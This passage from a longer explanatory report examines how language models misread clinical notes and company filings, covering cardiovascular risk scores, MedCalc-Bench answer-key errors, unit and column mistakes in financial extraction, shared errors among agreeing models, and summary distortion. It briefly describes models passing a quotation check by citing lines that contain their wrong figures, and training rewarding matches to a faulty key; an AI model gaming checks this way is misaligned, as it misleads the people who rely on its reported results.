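The researchers tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3), each in three configurations. In the standalone configuration, a single prompt asked for the score and all its components. In the second, the model received passages that a search tool had retrieved from medical literature and answered a separate question about each component, and ordinary code added up the answers. The third, called the pipeline, also used separate questions and code, but heart specialists wrote the instructions, which defined each item and listed indirect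 evidence for it. For example, a high HbA1c, a blood marker of long-term sugar levels, counted as diabetes even if the letter never named the disease.

The researchers grouped the scores into treatment categories and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also calculated the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors extra weight. The figures below are averaged over the three scores, and those for the three configurations are also averaged over the six models.

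| Source of the score | Mean alpha | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieved literature, code does the sum | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model with specialists' instructions, code does the sum | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians, as documented | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Most of the pipeline's lead came from better reading, which Roeschl and colleagues attribute to the specialists' instructions. The configuration in the second row used the same kind of code and reached an alpha of only 0.39. Code did remove the very large errors in EuroSCORE II, which dominate the error of 5.81. The error column also mixes points with percentages, so alpha is the fairer summary.

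The instructions helped with items such as high blood pressure, which HAS-BLED counts only if systolic pressure is above 160 mmHg. Models working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. They had read the letter correctly but applied the everyday meaning of "high blood pressure" instead of the score's definition. Across the CHA₂DS₂-VASc items, average accuracy rose from 91.7% for the models alone to 97.4% in the pipeline. If errors were independent across its seven items, this would raise the share of fully correct forms from about 55% to 83%. EuroSCORE II has 18 items, so on the same assumption only about 40% of its forms would be fully correct at the pipeline's average accuracy of 95.0%.

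Newer models made little difference. *Development of an LLM Pipeline Surpassing Physicians in Cardiovascular Risk Score Calculation*, the team's November 2025 preprint, tested five models on the same patients, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and PaLM 2. The mean alpha was 0.79 for the pipeline and 0.32 for the models alone, almost the same as in the 2026 version. The comparison is limited because two models appear in both versions and averages can hide gains by individual models, but the result fits the idea that unclear definitions limited the models more than poor reading did.

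### What the comparison with physicians measures

The physicians' 0.31 is based on scores that the researchers copied from letters and meeting protocols. Nobody asked the physicians to recalculate them with the definitions in front of them. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that busy doctors may have reused old scores or misremembered the rules, and they advise treating the comparison as one with routine practice, not with physicians at their best. For HAS-BLED, the physicians' alpha was −0.06, no better than chance, but they had documented that score for only 20.1% of the atrial fibrillation patients, or about 36 people.

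The study shows that the scores in hospital files are often wrong. It can't show that a model reads a letter better than a cardiologist with the same letter, the same definitions and enough time, because cardiologists working that way produced the reference labels. Treating physicians may also have known things that were missing from the file. Roeschl and colleagues reply that unrecorded risk factors would have raised the physicians' scores, but those scores were lower on average. That answers most of the objection, although a doctor can also know that a diagnosis in the file is out of date.

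Some scoring errors changed whether a patient qualified for treatment. Among 142 atrial fibrillation patients with a documented CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline correctly identified 11 who qualified for anticoagulants but did not qualify under their physicians' scores, and two who may not have needed them. Both the pipeline and the physicians missed two more patients who qualified. These treatment changes are hypothetical and come from one hospital, whose own specialists wrote the prompts. A hospital with different documentation habits might need new prompts.

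### Separating reading from arithmetic

The researchers recalculated each standalone score from the components the model had reported. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the two totals matched in more than 97% of cases for every model, so the models could add up points. For EuroSCORE II, they matched in only 0% to 15.8% of cases for five of the six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but many of its final values still didn't follow from its own components, so a doctor couldn't trace them.

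EuroSCORE II is harder than an additive score because it converts a weighted sum into a probability with the logistic function, so each item multiplies the odds of death by a fixed factor. Suppose an extractor wrongly reports an item that doubles the odds. Even if the score is then calculated correctly, a patient with a true risk of 1% is assigned 2%, one with 3% is assigned 5.8%, and one with 12% is assigned 21%. The study's categories were below 4%, 4–8% and above 8%, so only the second patient changes category, although the third patient's risk is overstated by far more percentage points.

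A second study better isolated the calculation step. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 fictional outpatient notes in Portuguese and English. They asked 11 models to extract risk factors from the notes, estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke with the SCORE2 formula, and place each patient in one of three risk categories.

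The models extracted the traditional risk factors almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and invented items) between 0.97 and 0.99, but they were much worse at assigning risk categories. In the 20 notes to which SCORE2 applied, their agreement with a committee of cardiologists ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers put each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet with the published formula, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for all 11 models. Some models also gave categories that didn't match their own risk estimates. The two matched in only 37.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, the lowest share.

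Ten of the 11 models underestimated patients' risk category more often than they overestimated it. These errors don't cancel out across a clinic's patients, and the underestimates would delay preventive treatment for those who need it most.

The notes were only 100 to 200 words long, so near-perfect extraction from them is weak evidence of how well the models would handle a five-document hospital file. Extraction was much less accurate for less standard items, with F1 scores of 0.58 to 0.82, but the SCORE2 formula doesn't use those. The prompt omitted the formula and the thresholds by design, so "arithmetic" here includes recalling both and choosing the category.

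The same study tested doctors more fairly by having eight clinicians classify the same notes. Their pooled agreement with the committee was 0.52, but individual clinicians ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Eight of the 11 models equalled or exceeded the pooled figure. Six models confused the lowest category with the highest at least once, which no clinician did.

Not all the evidence favors calculating the scores in code. In *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, a study of 231 patients, language models calculated EuroSCORE II with a lower average error than an algorithmic method did. The result may depend on the model, as Gemini's exception in Berlin suggests. Whichever method is more accurate, code lets anyone repeat the calculation from the extracted values and see which one was wrong.

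Graders who sort errors into "reading" and "arithmetic" often check extraction first and calculation second, so if they wrongly accept a misread value, they count the wrong answer as a calculation error. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) reports this problem in a finance competition, where at least 10 of one system's 24 "calculation errors" had no arithmetic left to get wrong. The spreadsheet test avoids the problem because it replaces the calculation instead of judging it.

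### When the human reference is wrong

Reference labels usually come from people, who also make reading errors. *Evaluating human–large language model interaction in clinical prediction rule calculation* (Narang, Devisetti and colleagues, 2026) used notes from 750 emergency visits by injured children. A language model extracted the inputs for four rules that sort children by their risk of serious injury to the head, neck or abdomen. The researchers developed the prompts on 300 visits and compared the model with expert reviewers on the other 450. The model put 91% of children in the right category for the rule on head injury in children under two, and 95% to 98% for the other three rules. For those three, its accuracy was non-inferior to the experts', meaning that it was not worse by more than a preset margin of 7.5 percentage points.

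While building the reference labels, the team also used the model to look for the human reviewers' mistakes. It found 34, a fifth of all the corrections the team made. Correcting them changed the risk category of 11 children (2.4%), or about one child for every three errors. Many of the errors therefore did not affect the category, as with CHA₂DS₂-VASc. Rules of this kind typically classify a child as low-risk only if every warning sign is absent, so a missed sign changes the category only when the child has no others.

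*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports something similar in cancer care, where about 7.5% of the routinely recorded test values differed from the values reviewers found in the notes. Scoring against the recorded values would have penalized an extractor that read the notes correctly. Such mistakes in human labels also make it harder to correct a regression with a hand-checked sample.

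Checking human reviewers against a model reveals their errors only where the two disagree. If both overlook the same sentence in a long note, the wrong label stays in the reference and the model's matching answer is scored as correct. The 72% reduction in physicians' full reviews saves a lot of time, but shared errors are most likely to survive in the cases that nobody reads again.

### MedCalc-Bench: extraction errors in the answer key

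MedCalc-Bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests how well models compute 55 medical scores from patient notes. For its reference answers, GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the inputs, and scripts computed the scores. GPT-4's extraction errors therefore passed through fixed formulas into the answers used to grade other models.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro to recompute each of the 1,047 test answers from the note alone, and kept a new answer only if at least four copies agreed or nearly agreed. At least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused albumin with haemoglobin and extracted a value that no living patient could have. In another, a script counted the same feature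 twice in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. In a third, the question required a correction that applies only to patients with high blood sugar, although the patient's was low.

Physicians then recomputed 50 cases, most of them without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer in 74% of cases and with the original in 20%. These were the cases where the two answers differed most, so the 20% doesn't measure how often the original answers are right across the whole benchmark. Ye and colleagues also note that five copies of one model can share the same misunderstanding of a scoring rule, and a vote among them wouldn't reveal it.

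Errors in the calculators themselves are worse in one respect, because they affect every patient in the same way. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 such errors. In one chronic illness score, the misspelling "liver_diease" removed the liver points from every patient with liver disease. Another mismatch removed the chronic-health points from a score used in intensive care. Both errors would make the total too low even if every input were right.

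The same audit tested how much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from extraction. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to the prompt, the mid-range model GLM-4.6V rose from 52% to about 82% accuracy. GPT-5.2 then solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. Combined accuracy would be about 95% if GPT-5.2 also solved every case that GLM-4.6V got right. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to extraction. This split is approximate, partly because GLM-4.6V could run code and may have done so even in the test without the formula.

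A final answer can be marked correct even when the model misread an input. MedCalc-Bench accepts any number within 5% of the correct answer. The Cockcroft–Gault estimate of kidney function is proportional to 140 minus the patient's age, so a model that reads an age of 70 as 72 gets a result 2.9% too low and still passes. A model that reads a creatinine value in micromoles per litre as milligrams per decilitre fails, because its result is about 88 times too small. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty or outdated cases and then required the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic all to be right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, though part of that drop comes from a much stricter rounding rule rather than hidden reading errors.

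Developers also use the benchmark's answers for training. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when its answer matches the answer key, so if the key counts a feature twice, the model earns a reward for making the same mistake. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with identical settings, one on the original answers and the other on the recomputed ones. Accuracy on the 50 physician-checked cases rose from 28% to 38.4% for the copy trained on the original answers and to 51.9% for the copy trained on the recomputed ones.

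On a larger test of 887 cases, the gap was 8.7 points. The answers for that test came from the same procedure as the second copy's training answers, which favours that copy. The 50 physician-checked cases don't have this problem, but they overstate the typical gap because the researchers chose them for disagreement. On three related medical tests, the second copy led by about one point.

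## Debt terms and figures read from company filings

Companies with shares on a US exchange file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lenders read these reports for amounts such as total debt and yearly earnings. Investors often want the same amounts for each *segment*, a part of the business that the company reports on separately. Both also look for *covenants*, which are limits a loan places on the borrower, such as keeping its debt below four times its yearly earnings. Breaking a covenant can give lenders control over decisions that managers normally make.

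The arithmetic is simpler than for a stroke score, but the documents are longer and much less uniform. Managers decide how to divide a company into segments, and the details are partly in tables and partly in footnotes. In its 2024 report, for example, Adobe breaks its Digital Media segment down into products such as Creative Cloud and Document Cloud. Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026) report in *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* that commercial databases typically leave out this lower level, and that one widely used segment database has no 2017 entry for the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, although the company's report contains segment figures. Core earnings, meaning profit without one-off gains and losses, are no easier to extract, because companies use different terms and group items differently. Deciding what to exclude also takes judgement and can't be done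 by a mechanical rule, according to an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025).

Covenants can be even harder to extract. A covenant's limit may be in a loan agreement attached to the filing as an exhibit, or it may be a formula instead of a number. Some covenants apply only after the company has borrowed more than a certain amount.

### Right digits, wrong unit or column

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In November 2026 each model answered 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings from 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages, and the model had to return the figure, its scale, the page number and a word-for-word quotation containing the figure. For 125 questions the figure was not on any of the pages, and the right answer was "not found". The answer key came from the machine-readable tags that companies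 attach to their figures.

| Type of item | Average of the ten models | Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Main statements, current period | 79% | 94% |
| Quarter versus year to date | 72% | 96% |
| Main statements, earlier period | 67% | 93% |
| Tables in the notes | 67% | 88% |
| Units and per-share figures | 50% | 79% |
| Segments | 46% | 71% |
| Numbers in running text | 41% | 58% |

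Software then checked, without using the answer key, that each quotation appeared on the cited page and that the figure appeared in the quotation. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed both checks. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were figures for the wrong item.

A financial table usually gives its scale once, in a heading such as "in millions", and its dates once, at the top of each column, so the line that the model quotes contains neither. One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which holds four figures, and answered −2,874 (in millions). The correct figure was 3,145, from another column of the same line. The wrong answer passed the check because the quotation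 was real and contained the digits.

A quotation from an ICE recruit's résumé would have exposed the error, because it would have included the words "compliance officer". Quoting only a figure from a filing doesn't expose a unit or column error, because the units statement and column header are left out. Nandula suggests making the model quote those too, and checking that they belong to the figure.

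Letting models retry after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and it clearly increased that number for four of the ten models. Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 of them became wrong answers that passed, since a model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong figure. Letting models reason at length before answering reduced these errors for all five models that offer it, from 112 to 56 for gpt-oss-20b, for example, but the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B often reached its output limit before it answered, and its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6%.

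An AI assistant reviewed the quality of the questions, and Nandula didn't verify the full sample. In 30 questions the page gave no units, so the models couldn't be expected to get the scale right. Excluding those questions lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%.

The strongest models of 2026 are far larger than these ten, and the evidence on them comes from related tasks. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models count the specific items, such as names, dates and amounts, in managers' answers to analysts and divide by the number of words. Models from late 2025 estimated the length of the text at between a tenth and three times its true value. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated it at about half to one times the true value. Their ratios still had correlations of only 0.57 and 0.65 with a direct count, which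 a few lines of code can do exactly.

Finding the right document adds further errors. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on 7,500 questions about filings from 43 companies. Accuracy was 18.60% lower on questions that followed one company over several years, and 14.35% lower on comparisons between companies, than on questions about a single document. On both kinds of question, the models mixed up years and companies more often. GPT-5 is from 2025, so newer models may do better.

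Results can also change from one run to the next. Bollwerk's *How Far Have Open-Weight LLMs Come?*, from around mid-2026, scored models on how many warning signs they found in 8-K filings, which companies submit after important events. The best, a Claude Opus model, reached 0.73. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 0.46, 0.41 and 0.28 on three identical runs. Bollwerk is a company reporting its own test on its own blog, so the ranking deserves less weight than the variation between runs.

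### One misread debt figure in a default screen

A company might report total debt of 3,000 and EBITDA of 600 in tables headed "in millions". EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of the cash a business produces. The company's *leverage ratio*, which is debt divided by EBITDA, is 5.0. A lender's screen that flags every company above 4.0 as a default risk would flag this company.

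If the extractor reads the debt in thousands instead of millions, the company appears to owe $3 million. Its ratio drops to 0.005, and the screen passes it as one of the safest borrowers on the list. If the extractor misread both debt and EBITDA this way, the errors would cancel and the ratio would still be 5.0. If it misread only EBITDA, the ratio would be 5,000, which is high enough for someone to notice and wouldn't change the flag anyway. A ratio near zero is harder to recognize as an error because some companies have almost no debt. Checking the debt against a related figure would expose the error, though. If the company paid $180 million in interest, a debt of $3 million would imply an interest rate of 6,000%.

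Figures from the wrong period look even more ordinary. Suppose the company's debt was $1,800 million a year earlier. An extractor that takes last year's column gives a ratio of 3.0, and the company passes the screen. This error understates debt most for the companies that borrowed fastest. If fast borrowers default more often than others with the same debt, the error is differential, and the screen is most lenient with companies it should screen strictly.

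Small random errors in debt can push only companies near the threshold across it, while a scale error can push any company across. Suppose the threshold is a ratio of 4 and the extractor misreads the debt of each of 1,000 companies by a random amount of up to 5%. Only companies with true ratios between about 3.8 and 4.2 can end up on the wrong side. If 40 companies are in that range, about 10 will be misclassified, roughly half in each direction.

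If the true average leverage of the 1,000 companies is 3.0, the small errors typically shift it by about 0.003. The ratio of 0.005 does the most harm to the one company but lowers the average by only 0.005. The ratio of 5,000 raises the average from 3.0 to 8.0, though the company is still correctly flagged.

Analysts who relate leverage to defaults often use its logarithm, which a thousandfold error moves up or down by 6.9. Suppose log leverage has a standard deviation of 0.5 across companies (a variance of 0.25), and the extractor makes this error for a random one in 1,000 companies. The error variance is about 0.001 × 6.9², or 0.048, so the reliability ratio is 0.25 / 0.298, or 84%. If every company's figure instead had a random error of up to 5%, the ratio would be 99.7%.

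In Nandula's test, about 6% of answers to answerable questions, averaged over the ten models, had scale or unit errors that passed the check. If all of these were thousandfold errors and nobody removed the impossible values, the slope would shrink to less than a tenth of its size. In practice analysts trim extreme values, which removes the ratio of 5,000 but may well leave the one of 0.005.

### Covenants that four extractors missed

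A common safeguard is to run several models and send a document to a person only if the models disagree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, November 2026) tested this safeguard on debt covenants. The question for each annual report was whether it contained a numerical covenant threshold, such as a maximum leverage ratio of 4.00 to 1.00.

Gun started with 165,596 annual reports filed between 2000 and 2025, leaving out property trusts and issuers of asset-backed securities. Within each year, Gun sorted the reports into short, medium and long ones and drew 200 at random from each group, for a total of 15,600. Keyword rules then picked out the passages that seemed relevant, typically about 12% of a document. Four open models (two versions of Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super) read the same passages with the same prompt.

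To find out how often the four models were wrong together, Gun randomly sampled 420 reports from groups based on the models' votes. Frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read each report in full, including exhibits, and answered the question directly.

| Answers of the four extractors | Reports read in full | Reports with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 140 | 138 |
| Split | 60 | 48 |
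| All no, with a debt exhibit | 60 | 11 |
| All no, without a debt exhibit | 120 | 5 |
| All no, because the keyword rules found no passages | 40 | 0 |

A unanimous "yes" was nearly always right, while a unanimous "no" was wrong in 16 of 220 reports (7%). Gun had oversampled reports with debt exhibits, which are rare among the unanimous "no" answers. After weighting for this and adding 50 misses from a separate check, Gun estimated that 5.2% of all unanimous "no" answers were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%).

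About 31% of all reports contained a threshold, and all four extractors missed it in about 3.7% of all reports, or roughly one in eight of those that had one. If each extractor independently missed one threshold in ten, all four would miss the same one only once in 10,000.

The 5% share of wrong "no" answers depends on what counts as a covenant. Gun's definition includes *incurrence tests*, which a company must meet before it takes a step such as borrowing more or paying a dividend, and trigger levels at which some other limit takes effect. Counting only plain *maintenance tests*, which a company must meet at every testing date, lowers the share to about 1%. A lender screening for companies close to a breach would care mostly about maintenance tests and could use the lower figure, but a researcher who wants to know how tightly loan contracts bind companies would need the higher one.

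None of the 16 missed covenants was a clause that the models had in front of them and simply overlooked:

- In five reports, the keyword rules had not selected the passage with the clause.
- In two, the threshold was a formula, and a later rule counted only thresholds that convert to a number.
- In eight, the prompt didn't ask the models to record that kind of clause as a threshold.
- In one, all four models extracted a minimum interest coverage of 2:1 correctly. The sentence ran over a page break, though, so their quotations didn't match the text exactly, and the software discarded all four.

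A stronger model given the same passages and instructions would also have missed most of these, because the errors came from outside the model, as they did with the VA contracts cut off after 10,000 characters.

The 50 additional misses came from a rule for discarding thresholds that do not apply to debt, such as the capital that regulators require banks to hold. When Gun switched the rule off, all four models changed their answers from "no" to "yes" on 56 reports, all of which did contain a debt covenant. Six of these were not among the 50 misses because they counted as "yes" once the exhibits were included. In most of the 56, all four models had labelled a loan covenant as a regulatory requirement. The prompt may have contributed, since its list of regulatory terms included leverage and liquidity requirements, which loan agreements also contain.

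The two frontier readers gave the same label for 410 of the 420 reports, and Gun decided the other ten. The readers are language models too, so they may share blind spots, and the true error rate could be higher or lower than 5%. Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. Of the 30 for which the readers had a settled label, Gun agreed with them on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four.

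### Why agreement hides a shared error

Think of each extractor's answer as the sum of a true value, an error that all the extractors share and an error of its own:

answer A = truth + shared error + A's own error

answer B = truth + shared error + B's own error

The difference between A's and B's answers is A's own error minus B's own error, because the truth and the shared error cancel. Any measure of agreement built from such differences is therefore unaffected by the shared error, however large it is. Gun proves this for amounts and for yes/no answers.

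Suppose a company owes $3,000 million, but $400 million of it appears only in an exhibit that the extractors don't read. Three extractors return $2,600 million, and a fourth misreads a digit and returns $2,680 million. Because the answers differ, the report goes to a reviewer, who looks at the same pages and corrects the fourth answer to $2,600 million. All four answers now agree, but they are $400 million too low. Averaging the original answers would have given $2,620 million, which is still $380 million too low.

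Gun's data show the same effect on a large scale. The pipeline could count thresholds from the main report alone or from the report and its debt exhibits. Including the exhibits raised the share of reports with a threshold by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, from 20–22% to 23–25%. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, because most of the affected reports switched from "no" to "yes" for both models. Two models run later on the same passages gave similar results.

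Including or excluding exhibits also changes the measured historical trend. Without exhibits, the share of reports with a covenant threshold rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025. With exhibits, it rose by less than 8. In the early years, companies attached debt exhibits more often and were less likely to state the threshold in the report itself, so leaving the exhibits out caused more errors in those years and made the rise look larger. All the models agreed about the trend in both cases.

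More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem if they use only the extractors' answers. Gun fitted a Dawid–Skene model, a standard method that estimates each labeller's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, without reference labels. The model gave a probability below 0.01% that a report with four "no" answers contained a threshold, but the full readings put it at about 5%, because the method can't distinguish an error that every extractor makes from a correct answer.

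Models also share errors that don't come from the rules around them. In another test, Gun had twelve models from nine developers judge whether passages in 500 documents described a covenant binding the company, and compared the results with labels from a frontier model. The two models in a typical pair disagreed with the frontier model on the same item 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Gun also checked 11 documents where all twelve models disagreed with the frontier model, and found that the frontier model was wrong in seven. Correcting those labels left the ratio about the same, at 5.6.

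Disagreement between models does show that something is wrong. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models from different companies score the same 1,946 earnings calls on 13 qualities. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the calls was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for the ratio of specific items to words, even though the prompt defined that ratio exactly.

Averaging the seven scores gave a much more stable ranking, with an average reliability of 0.84. That figure comes from comparing the variation all the models share with the variation they don't. If all seven misread a call the same way, the misreading counts as shared variation and makes the average look more reliable. So averaging several models helps against their individual quirks, but the average's reliability is weak evidence that it is right.

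Gun recommends publishing three things alongside an agreement rate: which documents and clauses count, the share of reports that each extractor flags, and the number of reports that switch together when a rule changes. These don't replace reading a random sample of the reports on which the extractors agree.

### Rules that change the variable while the model stays the same

*From Prompt to Variable* (2026), Gun's companion study of the same 15,600 reports, examines such rules more closely. The four models searched the reports for economic shocks that had affected the companies, such as the 2008 financial crisis or Covid-19. Gun saved their answers and then changed only the rules for processing them.

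For each section, a model returned separate lists of risk factors, past and current shocks, and future shocks. If any quotation in any list failed a check, the software discarded all three lists. In the report of the chipmaker Skyworks Solutions, 4 of 32 quotations about risk factors failed because bullet points split them, so the software also discarded two lists of shocks that had passed. Each of the four models lost less than 12% of the risk sections this way, but they lost different ones, so only 77.6% survived for all four. Checking each list separately raised that share to 98.6%.

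The all-or-nothing rule lost long sections more often, because they contain more quotations and so more chances to fail. Excluding placeholders, it kept only 61% of sections from before 2010, compared with 75% overall. Treating the lost sections as reports without shocks would therefore have understated the share with a shock most in the early years. If the lost sections were treated as unknown, that share could have been anywhere from 65% to 90% under the all-or-nothing rule, compared with 86% to 88% with separate checks.

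The choice of sections and labels made a bigger difference. Researchers could read only the risk factors section, or add the business description and the managers' discussion of results. They could also count only named events, or include a leftover category for other economic shocks. The table shows how these choices changed Gemma 4 26B's answers in 8,987 reports. The last column compares how often companies with and without a shock showed signs of financial distress, after adjusting for year, industry and length.

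| Sections | Events counted | Reports with a shock | Difference in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Named | 33.7% | −3.0 points |
| All three | Named | 45.6% | −2.1 points |
| Risk factors | Named and other | 69.0% | 0.0 points |
| All three | Named and other | 89.4% | +5.3 points |

Companies that had suffered a shock were less likely to be in distress under the narrowest rules and more likely under the broadest. The coefficient rose for all four models, but the change was statistically detectable only for the two Gemma models.

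Part of the reversal probably comes from misfiled records. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, checked samples of the extracted shocks. Each rejected 17 of 68 records in Gemma's leftover category because they described things like a company's own losses rather than economy-wide or sector-wide events. They rejected at most two of the 54 named events for that reason. A company's own losses are closely related to distress, so counting them as shocks creates a link between shocks and distress. When Gun removed leftover records that mentioned words like "losses" or "default", the difference under the broadest rules fell from 5.3 to 2.1 points. That filter also removed some real market events, so it may have removed too much.

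The two checking models judged only 25% to 44% of the extracted records fully valid under a strict definition, which also required that the shock had already affected the company. Without that condition, the share was about 60% to 65%. No human coder has confirmed these judgements, but they suggest that much of the variable is error under any of the rules.

### Omission and injection in summaries

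Many analysts have a model summarise a report first, then extract variables from the summary instead of the full text. William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal study how this affects the data in *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (revised July 2026). They distinguish *omission* from *injection*, which means inventing something that isn't in the source. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* (2026), they measured both in summaries of risk disclosures and earnings calls from S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024. The summaries came from GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, all now older models. Grieser and co-authors treat these errors as a systematic result of how models transform text, not as noise that cancels out over many documents.

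For a yes/no variable, omission lowers sensitivity and injection lowers specificity. The two errors can nearly cancel in a total, as with the survey incomes near the eligibility line, so a count of companies with serious lawsuits may be about right even when the list of those companies is inaccurate.

Omissions are unlikely to be random. A practitioner at the forecasting company FutureSearch had models summarise the annual reports of all S&P 500 companies and compared the summaries with long-term forecasts for the same companies. The summaries missed critical information and favoured descriptions of the business and its strategy, where companies seldom report bad news.

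An omission can also change a decision, even when every number is correct. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives an example from an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Managers said they couldn't yet put a figure on the business from Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield, and couldn't rule out further problems with older helicopter and missile programmes. A summary by GPT-5.4-mini called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning about the older programmes. A summary by DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept both qualifications. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then made an investment decision from each text. Its decision was neutral when it read the full transcript or the DeepSeek summary, but favourable when it read the GPT summary.

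The researchers chose this case to illustrate a method for picking the better summary, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. The method checks each summary against passages from the source for overstated claims. It picked the DeepSeek summary without using any of the investment decisions.

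## Loan-default and cancer-prognosis predictors trained on extracted features

A lender can train a model on past loans to learn how much weight to give each extracted feature, instead of choosing the cut-off in a default screen by hand. As with the city's forecasts of childcare use, the learned weights allow for the extractor's usual errors, but only while the extractor keeps making the same kinds of errors.

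### Why a noisy predictor can be right on average

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how fit patients will be in three months, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model scores each patient's current fitness from the notes, with classical error and a reliability ratio of 0.70. True fitness is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and, on average, stays the same over three months.

Patients with a score of 40 are 20 points below the average of 60, but part of that gap is extraction error. Their true condition is on average only 14 points below (70% of 20), so a model trained on the scores learns to predict 46 for them, which is the average they actually reach. The same holds at every other score, so the predictions are calibrated.

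The predictions are less accurate because every patient with an extracted score of 40 gets the same one, although some have a true score of 55 and others 35. The extracted score leaves 30% of the variance in patients' true condition unexplained, no matter how many patients the hospital adds to the training data.

Error that depends on the outcome, called differential error, biases an effect estimate but can improve a predictor. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) shows that random error always weakens a model's ability to rank patients, while differential error can weaken or strengthen it. If the notes on patients who later decline are gloomier and the extractor scores these patients too low, the scores separate them from other patients better than the true values would. This advantage disappears if the notes or the extractor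 change.

### Loan officers' assessments, rewritten by ChatGPT

*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares default predictions based on loan officers' written assessments of borrowers with predictions based on ChatGPT's analyses of those assessments. The data came from a Chinese bank and covered 2,460 short-term loans to small businesses from 2008 and 2009, of which 60 ended in default. In early 2023, the researchers pasted each assessment into ChatGPT and asked for the factors that supported repayment and those that could lead to default. BERT, an older language model, converted either the officer's text or ChatGPT's into numbers, and a neural network combined those numbers with 18 ordinary credit variables.

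The table reports AUC and PR-AUC. AUC is the chance that a defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a borrower who repaid. PR-AUC reflects what share of the borrowers ranked riskiest actually defaulted. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.02.

| Inputs | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Credit variables only | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| Plus the officer's text | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Plus ChatGPT's version | 0.710 | 0.099 |
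| Plus GPT-4's version | 0.718 | 0.105 |
| Plus ChatGLM2's version | 0.633 | 0.067 |
| Plus Baichuan2's version | 0.633 | 0.067 |

The default predictor ranked borrowers better overall with ChatGPT's version of the text, but it identified the riskiest borrowers better with the officers' original wording. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT softened the officers' language about these borrowers. Text rewritten by the two smaller Chinese models, ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2, gave worse results than the original on both measures.

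Which version is more useful depends on how many loans the bank refuses. In a profit calculation on 738 test loans, the officers' text was more profitable up to about 70 refusals, and ChatGPT's version was more profitable beyond that. ChatGPT's lead peaked at 350 to 380 refusals, about half of all borrowers, but a bank with a 2.4% default rate would hardly refuse that many. The most profitable cut-offs meant refusing fewer than 20 loans, and in that range the officers' text was generally better.

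The test set contained only about 18 defaults, so the standard error of each AUC is about 0.07 by the usual formula. That is larger than the 0.043 gap between the model using the officers' text and the one using ChatGPT's. The comparison is a little more precise than this because both models ranked the same borrowers, but there are still too few defaults to tell which version is better.

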